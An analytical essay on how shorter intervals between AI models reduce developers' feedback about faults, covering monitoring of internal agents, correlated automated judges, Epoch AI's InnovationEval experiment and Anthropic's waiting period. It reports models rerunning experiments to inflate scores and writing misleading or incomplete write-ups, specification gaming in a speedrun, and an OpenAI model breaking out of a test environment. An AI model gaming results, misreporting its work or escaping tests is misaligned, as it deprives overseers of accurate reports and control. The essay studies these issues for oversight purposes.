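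Staff impressions alone would not have revealed the difference. However, participants only had to honour the deals from one market, in which every agent was Opus, so nobody lost money through a weaker agent. People might examine a bad deal more closely if they had to honour it. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and customers of a used-car dealer can't expect the same goodwill. One participant told Claude that it was important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler.

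Andon Labs has since moved on to businesses open to the public. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. Customers bargain with Luna much as Anthropic's staff bargained with the earlier agent. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, one customer got a free sweatshirt for promising a video, but Luna refused a similar request from a television reporter.

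Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that the café's AI agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Many of the café's problems, like these, did not involve manipulation. An agent running an office shop that sells cans and crisps has little opportunity to make such mistakes, even if customers try to manipulate it.

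### Which cases become public

These cases are not a fair sample of what internal use catches and misses. Outsiders who discover a fault complain in public and the company has to explain itself, whereas staff who find one before release usually fix it and nobody else hears about it. Developers publish some of these internal discoveries, such as the incidents with Claude Mythos Preview, but not all of them.

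Selective publication can greatly distort the public record. Suppose a developer introduces 100 faults in a year, staff catch 95 through internal use before release, and outsiders find the other five. If the company publishes two of the faults staff found and all five that outsiders found, readers might conclude that staff miss five faults in seven, or about 70%, when the true figure is 5%.

The record can also understate failures, because it omits faults that nobody noticed or that users tolerated without reporting. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, dates the newsroom losses to 18 December 2025, when the article appeared, although the trouble had begun within days of the machine's arrival in mid-November. A newspaper's involvement makes a failure far more visible, whereas a small business with the same problem might have unplugged the machine and told nobody.

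The published cases can show that a kind of gap exists, such as a display change hiding a bug from an entire company. To estimate how common such gaps are, a developer would have to list every fault it confirmed over a fixed period, including those it fixed before release, with the date each began and whether staff or outsiders noticed it first. Anthropic has published most of this information for three changes to Claude Code, but no developer has done so for a full year.

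## How faster AI development changes the feedback

A list of faults covering a full year would now span several models. During an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If each model went into internal use as soon as it was ready, Anthropic had only a month or two to find its faults before the next model finished training.

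### Consequences and successors

Let T be the model interval, the time between a model entering internal use and the developer training its successor. Assume that staff spread their work with the model evenly over this interval, and that each piece of work has one consequence worth knowing about, such as a bug. The delay before the consequence appears follows an exponential distribution with a mean of d days, so a consequence that hasn't appeared yet always has the same chance of appearing the next day.

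For work done t days before the end of the interval, the chance that its consequence is still hidden at the end is e^(−t/d). Work from the first day has had T days to show its consequence and work from the last day has had almost none, so we average this chance over every t from 0 to T. The average is (d/T)(1 − e^(−T/d)), and the developer knows about the rest:

1 − (d/T)(1 − e^(−T/d)).

| Mean delay | An outcome that might take about this long | T = 120 days | T = 45 days | T = 14 days |
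|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | A training job crashes, or server errors jump | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| 30 days | Users notice a fault in a product and staff trace it | 75% | 48% | 20% |
| 365 days | Code proves hard to change, or an attacker finds a security flaw | 15% | 6% | 2% |

These percentages are illustrative, since no developer has published measurements of how long the consequences of AI-written work take to become known. Individual cases give some idea of the range. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1* recounts that OpenAI took about a week to realise that one of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. The memory bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days, the fault in Codex lasted 100 days, and one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents went unnoticed for seven months. Somebody eventually found all of these problems, so typical delays may be longer.

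The share depends only on the ratio of T to d, so if intervals become eight times shorter, consequences have to appear eight times sooner for the developer to know the same share of them. The exponential distribution also gives a higher share for short intervals than a fixed delay would, because it lets some consequences appear almost at once. If every consequence took exactly 30 days to appear, the developer would still know about 75% of them after a 120-day interval, but none after a 14-day one.

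Developers also need time to act on what they find, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model. If building new tests and adjusting the training takes the last seven days of the interval, only consequences that appear before then can influence the successor. With a mean delay of 30 days, the share of consequences that appear in time falls from 75% to 70% for the long interval and from 20% to 5% for the short one.

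Consequences that appear too late to help with the next model can still help with a later one. But with 14 days between models, a bug that surfaces after 60 days is evidence about a model from four versions ago. The newest model may no longer make that mistake, or it may have learned it from training data that the old model prepared.

AI can shorten some of the delays. Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs took two hours instead of two or three days, and a model that searches code for security flaws may find one before an attacker does. Other delays depend on events outside the developer. Anthropic points out, for example, that greater intelligence is not enough to find out what a drug does over decades of use.

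### More agents and more failures

Faster development also comes with more internal use, which makes rare failures easier to find. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. A monitor checks each action before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That gives staff more than 20,000 blocked actions to learn from, although some were probably harmless.

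If a failure occurs once in a million sessions, a company that runs 100,000 sessions a day can expect 12 cases in 120 days but only 1.4 in 14 days. To expect 12 cases in 14 days, it would have to run nearly nine times as many sessions a day.

Daily work has to increase more when consequences are delayed, because each day's work also has less time to show its results. The company would need about 9 times as much work per day to learn of as many consequences in 14 days as it used to in 120 if the mean delay is one day, 32 times as much if it is 30 days, and 67 times as much if it is a year. Growth on that scale is possible. The value of Anthropic's internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, although this measures value rather than the number of tasks.

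When a developer trains a model's successor, it can't yet have seen consequences that take longer to appear than the model has been in use. If agents have used the model for 14 days, a failure that takes 40 days to appear won't have shown up, however many agents there were. A developer that counts only the failures it has seen by then will therefore underestimate slow ones.

In a fast takeoff, the target population of tasks would be mostly AI research, because that work produces the next model. Internal use includes these tasks. If a model misreports experiments or gives itself wider permissions while helping build its successor, it will do so at the developer, where staff have the logs.

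However, research results can be slow to check. The supervision method that Anthropic's agents found looked good in small experiments but did not transfer cleanly to larger models. During a takeoff, the larger model might be the one the method was supposed to keep safe.

### Who notices the failures?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, with people supervising. This work, combined with work in which AI did large parts under close human direction, made up more than 90% of the total.

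When people move from directing AI closely to supervising it, what they see changes. A researcher who directs each stage of an analysis may notice that half the rows have disappeared from a data file, while a supervisor who gets only the finished chart may not. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing.

Companies want to reduce human involvement further because human review limits how much AI can speed up development. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing a change used to take nine hours and reviewing it took one, even instant writing would make the process only ten times faster.

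This bottleneck is useful to the developer because failures in earlier changes have more time to appear while a new change waits for review, and because a person reads the new code before it runs. To review eight times as much code in the same number of hours, the company would have to cut a half-hour review to less than four minutes or let models do more of the reviewing.

Monitoring already depends mostly on models. Raj reports that Anthropic's system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach human reviewers. People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and would see about one in 20,000 if there were ten times as many agents and the same number of reviewers.

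Automated judges work well if their mistakes are unrelated to those of the model they check. If agents make an error in 10% of tasks and a judge catches 80% of the errors, uncaught errors remain in 2% of tasks. A second judge that is just as good and fully independent would reduce this to 0.4%. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the judges share with the agents, and therefore miss, one judge leaves errors in 6% of tasks and two leave them in 5.2%. Adding more judges of the same kind could not reduce this below 5%.

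Anthropic's judge and its code reviewer are both versions of Claude, so it matters a great deal how many errors they share. A judge from another company might share fewer errors with the reviewer, though models trained on similar data could still miss the same problems. People would have to check some of the work the judges approved to learn how much the errors overlap.

### Epoch AI's experiment

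In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which human checking changed the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published and the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model in training teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

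Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no internet access. It asked them to invent a technique for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and to beat a strong baseline. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

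Sol improved performance slightly, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Assessed generously, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure was 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only improvements within the task's scope. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups gave a more favourable picture. When they struggled to make progress, the models repeated almost identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be nearly two points above the true mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model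 in training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the methods were based on, according to the models' reasoning. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

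Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so for them the task was mainly to implement a known idea:

- GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for that name.
- Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.
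- Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it still didn't match the original result.

Both having ideas and carrying them out were therefore bottlenecks. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. The write-ups matter more for feedback than the scores. Epoch AI's staff checked each submission and found in the transcripts the information needed to correct the write-ups. An automated judge that read only the write-ups could easily have recorded two successes. A company with 30,000 agents can't check all of their research this way.

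Inflated reports can also contain real progress. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable introduced a technique that cut the best time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, after Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had found no improvement. It also gamed the task, partly knowingly, and people had to do substantial regrading to separate the real speedup from the rest. A developer that skipped this regrading would risk either discarding a good idea or building its next model partly on results that don't hold up.

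### Waiting before using a new model

Developers can also give consequences more time to appear by delaying the next step. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at developing later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei also proposes legislation that would include a speed limit of this kind for all frontier developers, and recommends a period of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

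The values below are the chances that the consequence of work done on the first day of a wait appears before the wait ends, for the same three mean delays as before.

| Mean delay | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 30 days | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| 365 days | 4% | 15% | 22% |

If staff spread the work over the whole wait instead, the figures for a 30-day delay fall to 20%, 57% and 68%. A developer therefore learns more if it gives the model plenty of varied work in the first few days.

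Fourteen days is enough to catch crashes, server errors and most of the misbehaviour that monitoring detects quickly. A billing fix that has to run for a month before anyone can trust it needs a longer wait, and 60 to 90 days would be enough. Even after 90 days, a developer will know little about whether the code is maintainable or hides a security flaw.

The 14-day wait also delays capabilities research, the use that matters most in a takeoff. Staff can learn from the model's other work in the meantime, some of which involves the same code and computing clusters, but the model still starts capabilities research without any record in it. The developer could partly fill this gap by testing the model on old research problems whose answers staff already know, as Anthropic does with CoBench. Staff don't have to wait for those outcomes, but old problems won't show how the model behaves when the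 answer is unknown and the result will shape its successor.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how much such waits would slow AI progress. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, the median delay in his group's model would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These longer delays assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. All these estimates are highly uncertain.

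Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

A developer can learn a lot from a delay even if it does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. If the consequences of work take 30 days on average to appear, about three-quarters of those from work done just before the six-week delay will be visible by the end of it. Staff can also use the time to look for faults. Anthropic moved people to security and monitoring, and The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But agents that continue research during the delay produce new work, and its consequences may still be hidden when pretraining begins.

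In September, Amodei had called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). That time would also let more slow outcomes appear. If consequences take a year to appear on average, 63% of those from today's work would appear within one year and 86% within two.

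Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the US lead over China allows without an international agreement. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### The dispute over pace

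How much of this feedback developers lose depends on how short the intervals become. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a fictional company keeps its strongest models for its own research and releases weaker ones to the public. The three Anthropic models that METR identified partly match this scenario. They were unreleased at the time of the report, so there was no public record of how they behaved in use.

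METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Mowshowitz writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI that can build its successors without people may be less than a year away. He adds that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

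Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI has effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable results and its abilities on open-ended ones.

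Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. Staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5. The two measures have different baselines and the staff figure is a self-report, but a gap that wide suggests that progress depends on more than individual researchers' output. However, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

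Both sides could be right, since AI research could speed up inside developers while other organisations change slowly. Anthropic considers this possible, and expects bottlenecks to determine how fast change feels to most people, even if AI laboratories work as fast as their computers allow.

Slow adoption would protect people, because fewer would depend on a model that nobody yet understands well. It would also leave developers with little outside evidence about their newest models. With a new model every 14 days, a hospital that had used one model for a year would have learned about a version 26 models out of date. If slow reviews and decisions also hold back research inside developers, the intervals between models may stay at around 45 days. Before training its next model, a developer would then know about nearly half of the consequences that take a month on average to appear, compared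 with a fifth at 14-day intervals.
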